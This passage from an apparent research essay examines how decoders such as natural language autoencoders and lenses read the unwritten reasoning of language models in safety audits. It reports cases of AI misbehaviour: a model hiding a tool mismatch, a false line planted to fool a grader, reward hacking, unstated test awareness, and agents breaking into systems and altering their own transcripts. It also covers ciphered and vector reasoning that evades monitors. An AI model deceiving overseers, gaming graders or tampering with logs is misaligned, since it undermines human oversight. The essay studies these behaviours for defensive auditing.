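Liu's control experiment shows that the 98.1% is not strong evidence that Qwen tracks the football. Liu gave the same decoder only the input embeddings of the current sentence, which are the numbers that stand for its words before the model has processed them, and the decoder scored 98.5%. It can read "Mary went to the garden" off each sentence and do all of the tracking itself. This is another case of decoder inference, here in a method that writes no sentences.

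The breakdown of results supports the same conclusion. A version that used the same hidden states and the same rule for objects, but kept no memory between sentences, scored 46.2%. The memory that raised this score to 98.1% was in the decoder.

The low scores don't show that Qwen loses track of the football either. A language model can attend to any earlier token when a question comes up, so it doesn't need to restate every object's location at the end of every sentence. If it works out the location only when someone asks, a decoder has to read the hidden states after the question. Bridge entities avoid this problem because the question is in the prompt from the start. An auditor who wants to read a model's inferences about a changing situation has to guess when the model will need them.

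### Models that reason in vectors

Some experimental models write no reasoning text at all between the question and the answer. They feed a hidden state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. In the notation of *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), if hₜ is the final hidden state at step t, the next input is

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

where g either leaves the state unchanged or applies a learned transformation. The two standard designs, Coconut and CODI, typically take about six such steps and then answer in text.

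These models remove the safeguard of readable text, and they might also break the condition that there is only one conclusion to find. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that writing a word commits the model to one next step and discards the alternatives, while a vector can in principle hold several candidates at once. But *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a linear map can reconstruct the written reasoning steps from these vectors with high fidelity, which would make the vectors only slightly harder to read than text.

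It makes sense to check whether the model needs the vectors before decoding them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, cut the vector steps short and forced an early answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors. Earlier work had suggested that Coconut searches several paths in parallel to solve them. It may still search while it reads the question, but it doesn't need the vectors to do so. Even if a decoder found a chain of logic in the vectors on these puzzles, the answer wouldn't depend on it.

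On grade-school math problems, the models did need the vectors, and decoding worked well. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In a Coconut version of GPT-2, the top decoded tokens of three vectors were 30, 40 and 70, in that order, with other vectors in between. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the top ten tokens of each vector for complete solutions like this one, and found them for 65–93% of the problems the models answered correctly, depending on the model. Some matches could be accidental, since small numbers are common in these lists.

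They then stopped assuming that the solution is known in advance, the assumption that matters most for auditing. Their method generates candidate steps that a vector might encode and tests each by changing the prompt. For example, if a vector encodes 10 × 3, giving Carmen a fourth crossword should change the decoded value from 30 to 40. The method found a confirmed chain of steps for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

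A model can answer incorrectly even when its intermediate steps are present. In an experiment with a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B, on problems built from templates with two intermediate values, both values could be read from the third and fifth vectors even when the final answer was wrong. Replacing these vectors with averaged vectors from other problems with the same values left accuracy unchanged, while vectors with different values lowered it. When the model answered incorrectly, an auditor could have seen that the first two steps were right and that the error came afterwards.

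Longer calculations are harder to follow. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models to update a number repeatedly. Each step multiplies the current value s by a new input x, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

Every intermediate value was readable in the vectors when a chain had two or three steps, but only the last one or two were readable in chains of four or more, including chains of 31. When Liang and Pan divided by a prime number such as 41 instead of 50, accuracy dropped sharply, and on long chains even the last intermediate value was unreadable.

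The proposed explanation is that some calculations let a model discard most of the earlier steps. In arithmetic modulo 50, multiplying by a number that shares a factor with 50 merges different values. Multiplying by 10, for instance, reduces 50 possible values to 5. Only 20 of the inputs from 1 to 49 share no factor with 50, so on average fewer than one step has passed since the last merger. The model therefore needs only a rough summary of the early history plus the last few steps. With a prime modulus, no values merge, so the model would have to carry the full value through every step, and it mostly fails.

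An auditor who decodes only the last step of a long calculation can't assume that the earlier steps are hidden somewhere, because the model may not have worked them out one by one. But these are three-layer models trained on a single artificial task, and their intermediate values may be readable because of how the models were trained. CODI learns partly by writing out worked solutions and matching the accompanying hidden states. When Liang and Pan removed both kinds of training, the readable intermediate values disappeared. A model that learned to reason in vectors without written examples might use a format that these decoders can't read.

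### Reasoning written in a cipher

A model could also write its reasoning in a form that people can't read. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to do this. It reasons in ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and then answers in plain English.

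The test used 50 questions with two intermediate steps. One question asked for the capital of the first American female astronaut's home state, which requires identifying Sally Ride and then California. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly. Allowing for spelling mistakes, its encoded reasoning named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%.

The decoding didn't use the cipher or the questions' answers:

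1. Apply the logit lens to every token of the encoded reasoning, and take the top English token.
2. Drop repeated words and those with low scores.
3. Have a small language model turn the remaining fragments into readable paragraphs.

A larger language model then compared the result with the true reasoning. The lens worked best around layer 58, while at layer 40 most of its output was gibberish. For a question about the president in 1905, the fragments from layer 58 included "find out where Roosevelt was born", "New York City" and "Albany capital". The finished paragraphs matched the true reasoning much better than paragraphs from other questions did.

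So the model apparently still worked in English internally and translated into the cipher near the end. This is encouraging because the procedure recovers a whole line of reasoning without a list of expected names. But the model did write these conclusions, in code. The lens read each word as the model was writing it, so the hidden state had to contain that word in some form. The procedure might do much worse on a thought that the model doesn't write at all.

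Fang and Marks also point out two ways they made the task easier. ROT-13 is a simple cipher that maps neatly onto English, and light fine-tuning on translations of the original model's reasoning probably left most of its internal representations unchanged. A model that developed a private language through reinforcement learning might not keep an English version of its reasoning internally.

### Competition mathematics in one pass

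A test of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on competition mathematics comes closest to the auditor's situation. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The useful conclusions were methods and intermediate values, often several per problem. Many problems can be solved in more than one way, and nobody knew beforehand which way the model would use.

The test ran openly available NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 900 problems from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school competitions. The prompt included ten solved examples and stated each problem five times, which helped the models slightly. The NLA described the hidden state at the last token before the answer. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description, and the median was used as the final grade.

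Most of the problems were too hard for the models, with Gemma solving 15% and Llama 18%. The clearest results come from the 123 easiest problems, of which each model got 45 right and 78 wrong.

| What the description did | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singled out that answer | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
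| Hinted at steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembled a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

Qwen's descriptions were much less useful than either.

One of the best descriptions, for a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), gave the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. More often, a description named a plausible method or number among several irrelevant ones.

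The one wrong answer with something like a chain of reasoning came on a problem that asked Gemma to count the three-digit numbers whose digits are different primes in increasing order. The description mentioned the "number of ways to choose 3 from 5", which is 10, and Gemma answered 10. There are only four one-digit primes, so the right answer is 4. The description seems to show what went wrong, but the graders found only two descriptions that identified a mistake with reasonable confidence across all 763 problems that Gemma got wrong.

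One of these two concerned the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The correct answer is 6, but Gemma's answer was 561. The description of its hidden state mentioned Carmichael numbers, a kind of composite number of which 561 is the smallest. When the researchers edited this idea out of the description and pushed the hidden state in the corresponding direction, Gemma's answer changed to 6.

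Two checks weaken this evidence. Claude Opus guessed the same mistake without seeing the description. And in a set of 65 promising cases, edits based on the problem's own description corrected Gemma's answer 11 times, while edits taken from a different problem corrected it 10 times. Often any edit was enough to change Gemma's wrong answer.

### Weak decoders or little reasoning

These results could mean that the NLAs are too weak to describe the reasoning the models do in a single pass, or that the models do very little such reasoning.

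There is direct evidence that the NLAs are weak. The researchers compared each NLA's reconstructions with a trivial baseline that returns the average direction of the hidden states for every problem. For Qwen, the average was closer to the true hidden states than the NLA's reconstructions were. When the researchers varied only the price in a single problem about how many cans of soup a dollar buys, the average was closer than the reconstructions from all three NLAs. The NLAs' errors were therefore larger than the differences that a change of price makes to the hidden state.

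An NLA can still detect a difference smaller than its typical error, just as a badly calibrated scale can show that one parcel is heavier than another. Gemma's NLA registered the changes in price, though Qwen's apparently did not. But such a tool can't be expected to report the details of a calculation reliably.

A second comparison tested whether the descriptions contain more than a good guess would. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw ten example descriptions and the text of a problem, but no hidden state, and invented a description. A single invented description usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten was as good. Picking one text out of ten takes at most 3.3 bits of information from the hidden state. So a good reconstruction is not evidence that the steps in a description came from the model.

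This also affects how to interpret the gap between right and wrong answers in the table. Gemma and Llama may reason their way to right answers and mostly guess the others. But an NLA that recovers the problem and the likely answer can also invent steps to connect them, which is much easier when the answer is right. Such invented steps can be convincing. An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B, given the hidden states over the problem text, wrote clean, correct solutions just as often when Qwen's own answer was badly wrong.

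It is plausible that the models did little reasoning, but the evidence is less direct. Both models failed most of even the easiest problems, so many of their answers may have been guesses. The intermediate values may also appear too late for the NLAs, which read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In Opus 4.5, the value 21 from the arithmetic example reached the top of the J-lens only at a depth of about 71%, and 42 came later still. If such values appear at similar depths in Gemma, even a perfect description of the NLA's layer might lack them. Results from linear probes trained on a small amount of data are consistent with this explanation. At the last layer, the probes predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time, but at the NLA's layer they did no better than always guessing "1".

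Both explanations are probably partly true. The average-direction comparison shows that these NLAs would miss details however much the models reasoned, so the test can't measure how much reasoning there was. For premise 4, the step from names to lines of reasoning remains unproven for current open NLAs, though better decoders might succeed.

Running the decoders on problems whose intermediate steps are already known from other evidence would separate the explanations. Anthropic could do this, since it has built NLAs for several Claude models. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, patching has shown at what depth Opus 4.5 uses 21 and 42. If an NLA that reads those layers doesn't mention the numbers, the decoder has missed values the model uses. If it does mention them, the next test should use problems with the same answer but different intermediate values, so that the NLA can't infer those values from the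 answer. The first such problems could use two soup prices that both allow four cans.

Testing stronger models would also help. GPT-5.5 multiplied four-digit numbers without writing out the steps in tests by Baherwani and colleagues, so it almost certainly computes intermediate values. With a model like that, we could no longer plausibly explain an empty description by saying the model had only guessed.

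## Unstated judgements and hidden aims in safety audits

Anthropic has used decoders to audit its models before release, when nobody knew in advance what the model had concluded. An auditor may look for a single inference, such as the result of a sum. They may also look for a judgement about the situation, such as "this is a test", which can affect everything the model does in a conversation, or for a standing aim, such as pleasing whatever scores the model's answers, which carries over from one conversation to the next.

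Only the single inference closely resembles a bridge entity, because it has a definite value and the model has to form it before using it. A judgement is less similar. The model may form it at any point or not at all, and there is often no known answer to check the decoder against. A standing aim is even less similar, because it is a tendency stored in the model's weights. A model that has learned to put chocolate in recipes keeps that tendency while it discusses tax law, but its hidden states may contain no sign of it then. A decoder can at best detect the aim when something in the conversation activates it.

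### A sum that contradicted the tool

In automated tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored tool outputs that were wrong or surprising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a case in which a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

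The transcript alone doesn't show where the 491 came from. Opus might have misread the tool's output, redone the sum after seeing it, or used an answer it already had. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that value. The descriptions also mentioned deception and an incorrect result, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that Opus registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

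The NLA's verbalizer could have done such an easy sum itself, so the researchers checked the verbalizer's account with an attribution graph. This method uses a sparse autoencoder to identify recurring parts of the hidden states, then estimates how much each part contributed to a particular output. A part corresponding to "ends with 91" was active while Opus read the original problem. Opus's answer drew on both this early result and the tool's 492, but more strongly on the early result.

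The attribution graph doesn't involve the verbalizer, so decoder inference can't explain the agreement. For this transcript, there is good evidence that the model formed the conclusion, that the decoder reported it correctly and that the model used it. The evidence about motive is weaker because it depends on the NLA not mentioning deception at earlier tokens, and an NLA can miss things.

### A mistaken guess about the user

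Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one of these transcripts, Opus replied in Russian to a user who mentioned vodka. The mention of vodka does not seem to explain the reply, because the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

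Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted mentions of languages in the NLA's descriptions for five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before Opus wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This rules out that the NLA simply mentions foreign languages often.

The descriptions suggested that Opus had become fixated on the user's supposed native language. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples were faulty, with the prompt translated into English but the reply left in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

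That is a success for the decoder as a source of hypotheses, but it is weaker evidence that Opus believed the user was Russian, since a model merely inclined to answer in Russian might lead to similar descriptions. The distinction didn't matter for fixing the data, but it matters a lot when an auditor wants to know whether a model believes it is being tested.

### Measuring unwritten suspicion of a test

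A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. A model that recognizes the test may behave better than usual, and it may not write down that it has recognized it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers posed by the company's own models, lists among its limitations that this evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

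One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did the following for each transcript:

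1. Pick 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out tool calls.
2. Generate an NLA description of the hidden state at each one.
3. Have a language model judge whether each description refers to a test or benchmark.
4. Count the transcript as "aware" if at least one of the 50 descriptions does.

A separate grader checked whether the model had written anything about being tested. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the NLA grader on 97% of them.

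The researchers ran this method on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability tests. On 10 of the 16, it flagged suspicion of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The model wrote down its suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test, where the NLA missed much of it. For comparison, the researchers also ran the method on 50 transcripts of ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, inside the company. It flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

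The 5% line comes from those two transcripts, which are not much to go on. With 2 hits in 50, the true rate in ordinary use could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5% and 14%, so an evaluation that scores 6% may be no different from everyday work. The rule that one description is enough also magnifies small differences. If each description has an independent probability p of mentioning a test, the share of aware transcripts is

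1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

A share of 4% requires a p of only 0.08%, and a p of 1% gives a share of almost 40%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the results only to compare evaluations or conditions. An awareness score of 20% doesn't mean that 20% of the time the model believes it is being tested.

In the first of two further checks, they took the difference between Opus's hidden states on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. They then added this difference to Opus's hidden states, or subtracted it, during six evaluations. Adding the difference raised measured awareness on all six and subtracting it lowered awareness on all six, even on multiple-choice knowledge tests where Opus never wrote about being tested.

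The second check used Claude to rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

### A belief or an artificial-looking prompt

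These results might show only that test prompts look artificial. Some of the descriptions that counted as showing awareness mostly just name a format, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", a reference to a well-known programming benchmark. A verbalizer that recovers part of the question from the hidden state could recognize the benchmark from its own memory. Even if Opus itself recognized the format, it may not have concluded that anyone was testing it, because people also paste exam questions into chatbots. A description such as "this is a safety evaluation context" is closer to the judgement an auditor cares about.

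The realistic rewrites can't settle whether the NLA detects a belief or just the features that make a prompt look artificial. They remove those features, so measured awareness should fall in either case. Anthropic had flagged some real users' messages as harmful or as attempts to get around its safeguards, and these are a better control. They superficially resemble safety tests, but nobody wrote them as tests, and measured awareness on them was low, though above zero. They are still an imperfect control, because a blunt request for something dangerous doesn't look much like the elaborate story about Kyle.

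Adding a difference to the hidden states or subtracting it, a technique called steering, is a more informative check because it leaves the prompts alone. But it changes the hidden states that the NLA reads, so a rise in measured awareness may show only that the NLA can detect a representation of testing that steering added. The fall after subtraction is better evidence because it suggests that the readings on ordinary test prompts also depend on this representation. Opus wrote its responses under steering, so their wording may have differed, which could explain part of the change.

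A model's belief that it is being tested should also affect its behavior. The blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarizes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, and in over 80% of them it said it suspected a test. When researchers steered it away from representations of testing, it took the harmful action in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though most versions of the steering produced rates between 0 and 5%. Steering in random directions had no such effect.

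*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports something similar with the Jacobian lens (J-lens). In some alignment evaluations, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when the representations of these words were removed, the model showed harmful tendencies it had not shown before.

So recognizing a test can affect what a model does, which supports the third premise for this kind of judgement. This doesn't show that the models were scheming. According to Henry, Anthropic thinks that recognizing a test mostly reminded Sonnet of its principles, and even the worst steered version took the harmful action no more often than the model's predecessor, which did so about 11% of the time. The experiments also didn't test the NLA's readings.

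An auditor could test those readings by running the same scenario many times and comparing the runs in which the NLA detects awareness with those in which it doesn't. If the model misbehaved less in the runs with detected awareness, the artificial look of the prompt couldn't explain the difference, because every run would have the same prompt.

### Unwritten reasoning about a grader

A model in training may also form a judgement about who will score its work. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a task and told it not to use macros. The model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. It never explained why in writing, but the NLA descriptions contained reasoning about a grader and presented the false line as a trick to mislead that grader.

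Anyone who reads the script can see that the line is false, but the motive comes from the NLA and needs checking. The model might have written the line while it still intended to avoid macros and then failed to correct it. A suspicious reader of the script would also think first of an attempt to fool a grader, so a verbalizer could have produced that explanation without finding it in the hidden states. This is much weaker evidence about motive than the 491 case, which an attribution graph supported.

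Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the same kind of reasoning in Opus 4.6 with a simpler task. The user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers:

reward(x) = 0.2 if x is even, and 0 otherwise

Opus always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The NLA descriptions mentioned the reward, a possible alignment evaluation, and both odd and even answers as options Opus was still weighing.

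The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of the hidden state at the end of the formula. They used the NLA's reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states, then added the difference to the model at that one token. Opus gave odd numbers more often, and the edit had a larger effect than a random one. The edit seems to have changed how the model represented the reward, which in turn changed its answer. It probably didn't work by making a particular number more likely, because it only replaced "reward" with "penalty".

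This is good evidence that Opus used a representation of the reward, but weaker evidence that the verbalizer had read one. The formula was in the prompt, so a person could have written the original and edited descriptions without looking at any hidden state, and the reconstructor would probably have produced a similar difference from them. A random change is also a weaker control than the edits from unrelated problems in the competition mathematics test. The behavior also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

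### A planted aim

Researchers test whether decoders can reveal a standing aim by using model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Its developers first trained it on invented documents about a nonexistent Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this.

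Claude Sonnet 4.6 then acted as the auditor. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, the auditor had to establish in its report that the model knew of these preferences as a documented flaw in reward models, rather than just list odd habits.

The auditor succeeded in some runs with only conversation and the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen this with earlier tools that lacked the training data. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and ran the NLA over the response, and the resulting descriptions labeled the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help the auditor. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's habits.

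The NLA's advantage depended on what else the auditor had. When the auditor could search only the data from the first stage of training, it found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. When it could search all the training data, it did worse, because it mostly looked in the later stages. The NLA helped in this case. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found in any condition, and mainly helped to explain the ones already found.

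This NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the model organism, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. When a hidden state encoded chocolate in a recipe, the verbalizer could have added from its own training that this was supposed to be a reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out knowledge latent in the model organism.

It hardly matters for the auditor's question which of the two copies the knowledge of the study came from, because both had the same knowledge. It does matter for the stronger claim that Haiku added the chocolate to score well. A verbalizer built from the ordinary Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the study, would give better evidence about that claim. This may be practical, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of a model.

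The J-lens multiplies each hidden state by a fixed matrix, so it can't draw on a memorized study in this way. In a model trained to cater to the biases of reward models, it showed "reward" and "bias". In a model disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". These readings make it more plausible that such models represent something about their aims while they act, but "reward" and "bias" would also fit a model that was trying to avoid bias.

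### Planted and natural aims

An aim that researchers plant may be easier to read than one that develops by itself. The Haiku organism learned about its aim from documents that described it, so a decoder had a ready-made phrase to find. A model that develops an aim through trial and error might have no such phrase. The auditor also knew that the model was misaligned and only had to find out how, whereas a model in a real audit may not have a hidden aim at all.

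Researchers can also compare a model organism with the model it came from. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this with open models that others had fine-tuned to have hidden behaviors. They compared individual neurons, the model's smallest computing units, before and after fine-tuning, and the differences helped an auditor find the behaviors. The method suits standing aims well because it can use the weights and doesn't depend on the aim showing up in a particular conversation. But if an aim develops gradually during ordinary training, there is no clean "before" version to compare with.

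A natural aim might instead be easier to read than a deliberately trained one. The developers of the Haiku organism trained it to conceal its aim in its replies, but a model with a natural aim may not conceal it. And if Nanda is right that concepts reused by many parts of a network tend to have one consistent representation, an aim that shapes behavior throughout a long training run might be easier to read than one added near the end.

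The evidence from natural cases is encouraging but covers something narrower. These cases include Opus's fixation on the user's language and Mythos Preview's reasoning about a grader, which nobody planted. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports another in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). It found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, and built probes that detect the signal. This does not show that the models "know", as the title says, because a signal can accompany reward hacking without being a recognition of it.

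Each of these readings covers one particular moment. An auditor could collect many of them to argue that a model has a lasting aim. If references to a grader turned up in thousands of transcripts, mostly where cheating was possible, the auditor could reasonably infer a lasting tendency.

A fair comparison of planted and natural aims would need models that develop a hidden aim on their own. Researchers could train several models on programming tasks with flawed tests, without any documents about cheating, and train others on the same tasks with sound tests. Auditors who didn't know which models were which would then try to identify the ones that had learned to cheat. If the auditors did much worse than with the Haiku organism, the published success rates would overstate how well real audits work.

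### How laboratories use these tools

Anthropic now treats this work as an everyday safety need. Lindsey (December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely toward research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Another is a series of incidents, including attacks on real computer systems, in which investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

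According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

Compute also limits how much text NLAs can describe. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every hidden state in a 10,000-token transcript, even at a single layer, requires generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this as roughly the practical limit, but transcripts in real audits are often longer.

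Linear probes take far less compute, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes them as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring. The next three layers are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people respond to what these find.

Some investigations have made no visible use of decoders. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry points out that the outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to alter those transcripts, and the investigators found that they had made small alterations in about 7% of the ones examined. The 91-page report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability".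 METR's investigators couldn't even send prompts to the main model involved.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim is right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

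One of Anthropic's arguments in that report is that its alignment assessment makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely. This argument depends on the assessment's ability to detect such misalignment, and Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher level of risk if there were one. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

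## What follows when nothing is decoded

A clean alignment assessment is reassuring only if the assessment would have found a problem if there were one. For decoders, this is premise 5, that a blank reading is evidence that the model didn't form the conclusion. The strength of that evidence depends on why the reading is blank, which an auditor usually can't tell from the reading alone.

### Blanks that are correct

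When a lens does not show a concept, the concept may be absent or the lens may have missed it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example of each, using the model that its developers had trained to please biased reward models. The researchers applied the Jacobian lens (J-lens) at the start of each response and looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words. Both words appeared repeatedly, even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither ever appeared in a comparison model without the planted aim, so the empty result there was correct. But the logit lens showed neither word even in the model that had the aim, so an auditor using only that lens would have seen no difference between the two models.

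*Train the Model, Not the Reader* calls these two situations a storage gap, where the hidden state lacks the content, and a readout gap, where the hidden state has the content but the natural language autoencoder (NLA) omits it. The paper measures both with small models trained on template-based texts, which make it possible to calculate what each hidden state could contain. One scenario showed a readout gap, because a probe could read certain facts 55–72% of the time but the NLA's output included them correctly only 15–26% of the time. For a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the paper attributes most of the missing details to a storage gap, though a fact missing from one hidden state may be present in another.

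### The wrong token or the wrong layer

The blackmail test of Claude Opus 4.6 is a rare check on an NLA because the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Those transcripts presumably contained something to find, yet the NLA detected less awareness than the model had written down. Sampling could explain part of this, since the method described only 50 random tokens per transcript. If a suspicion is readable at 20 of 2,000 tokens, the chance of missing all 20 is about 0.99⁵⁰, or roughly 60%. But sampling isn't the whole explanation, because the NLA sometimes showed no suspicion even right beside the written statement.

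Earlier content also stops appearing in the lens's output as a model reads on. The J-lens paper tested this with lists of 80 words, checking the lens at every comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far ranked in the top 25 at any of the relevant layers, and this number didn't grow as the list went on. When a list switched from animals to colors, a single color pushed most of the animals out. The model can still retrieve the earlier words through attention, so an auditor who applies the lens only at the end of a long prompt could miss content that the lens would have shown earlier and that the model can still use.

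At any single layer, the lens showed only one or two of the unrelated words. This matters for NLAs because those built by Anthropic read one layer at a time. In Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 model organism, terms about reward models disappear from the descriptions about two-thirds of the way through the network, which is about the depth that the open NLAs in the mathematics test read. Bazzani and Mossing modified NLAs to use hidden states from several layers and positions, aiming to handle long transcripts better and make fewer false claims. These changes improved results on several auditing tests.

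### Conclusions in a form the decoder can't express

The J-lens has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to name. For "photosynthesis", its best readout was "phot". The developers measured the effect on 126 multi-hop prompts whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The lens did well on single-token concepts, but its success dropped sharply as the names got longer.

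They then built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before w would naturally appear. The researchers averaged the model's hidden states at those stopping points to get μ_w, and computed the direction

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

Here μ is the average for the other words, Σ describes how hidden states vary across the passages, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The direction separates passages that lead up to w from the rest. With these directions, success stayed roughly constant regardless of name length, so the hidden states already contained the concepts with longer names. Someone has to choose the template lens's vocabulary in advance, so it can miss concepts outside that vocabulary. Like the tuned lens, it also sometimes decodes the final answer instead of the intermediate step.

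A decoder can also stop working when its model is trained further. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found that probes fitted to a model fell to near chance after 1,500 more training steps. The information was still there, since a simple mapping between the old and new hidden states restored the probes in all nine cases. An auditor who reused an old probe on an updated model could mistake its failure for evidence that the information was absent.

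Some content that strongly affects a model's output is unreadable with a lens from the start. A function vector is a direction, extracted from worked examples of a task, that can make a model perform the task when researchers add it to the hidden states. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found that these vectors often worked where the logit lens could not read the answer, which Nadaf had not expected. The lens could read the answer but the vector failed in only 3 of 72 combinations of task and model. The vectors worked best in layers 2–8, while the answer became readable through the lens only in layers 28–32.

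A simplified tuned lens closed only one of 14 such gaps. It could only rescale and shift each number in the hidden state separately, so a better decoder might have closed more. The logit lens is also known to be weak in early layers. Nadaf's result is therefore a reason for caution about blank readings from these lenses, but it doesn't show how the J-lens would do.

### Readable before the model can reason

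Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested whether a bridge entity becomes readable when a model learns to reason with it. They trained an eight-layer GPT-2 from scratch on invented facts. Some facts appeared in training both alone and inside two-hop questions, while others appeared only alone. The model went through three phases:

1. It memorized the training data.
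2. It learned to answer new two-hop questions built from facts of the first kind.
3. It also learned to answer questions whose first hop was a fact it had only seen alone.

In each phase, they tried to decode the bridge from layer 5, at the token for the first relation. They either applied the logit lens directly to the hidden state or copied that state into another question and let the remaining layers process it before decoding.

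| First-hop fact | Decoding | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
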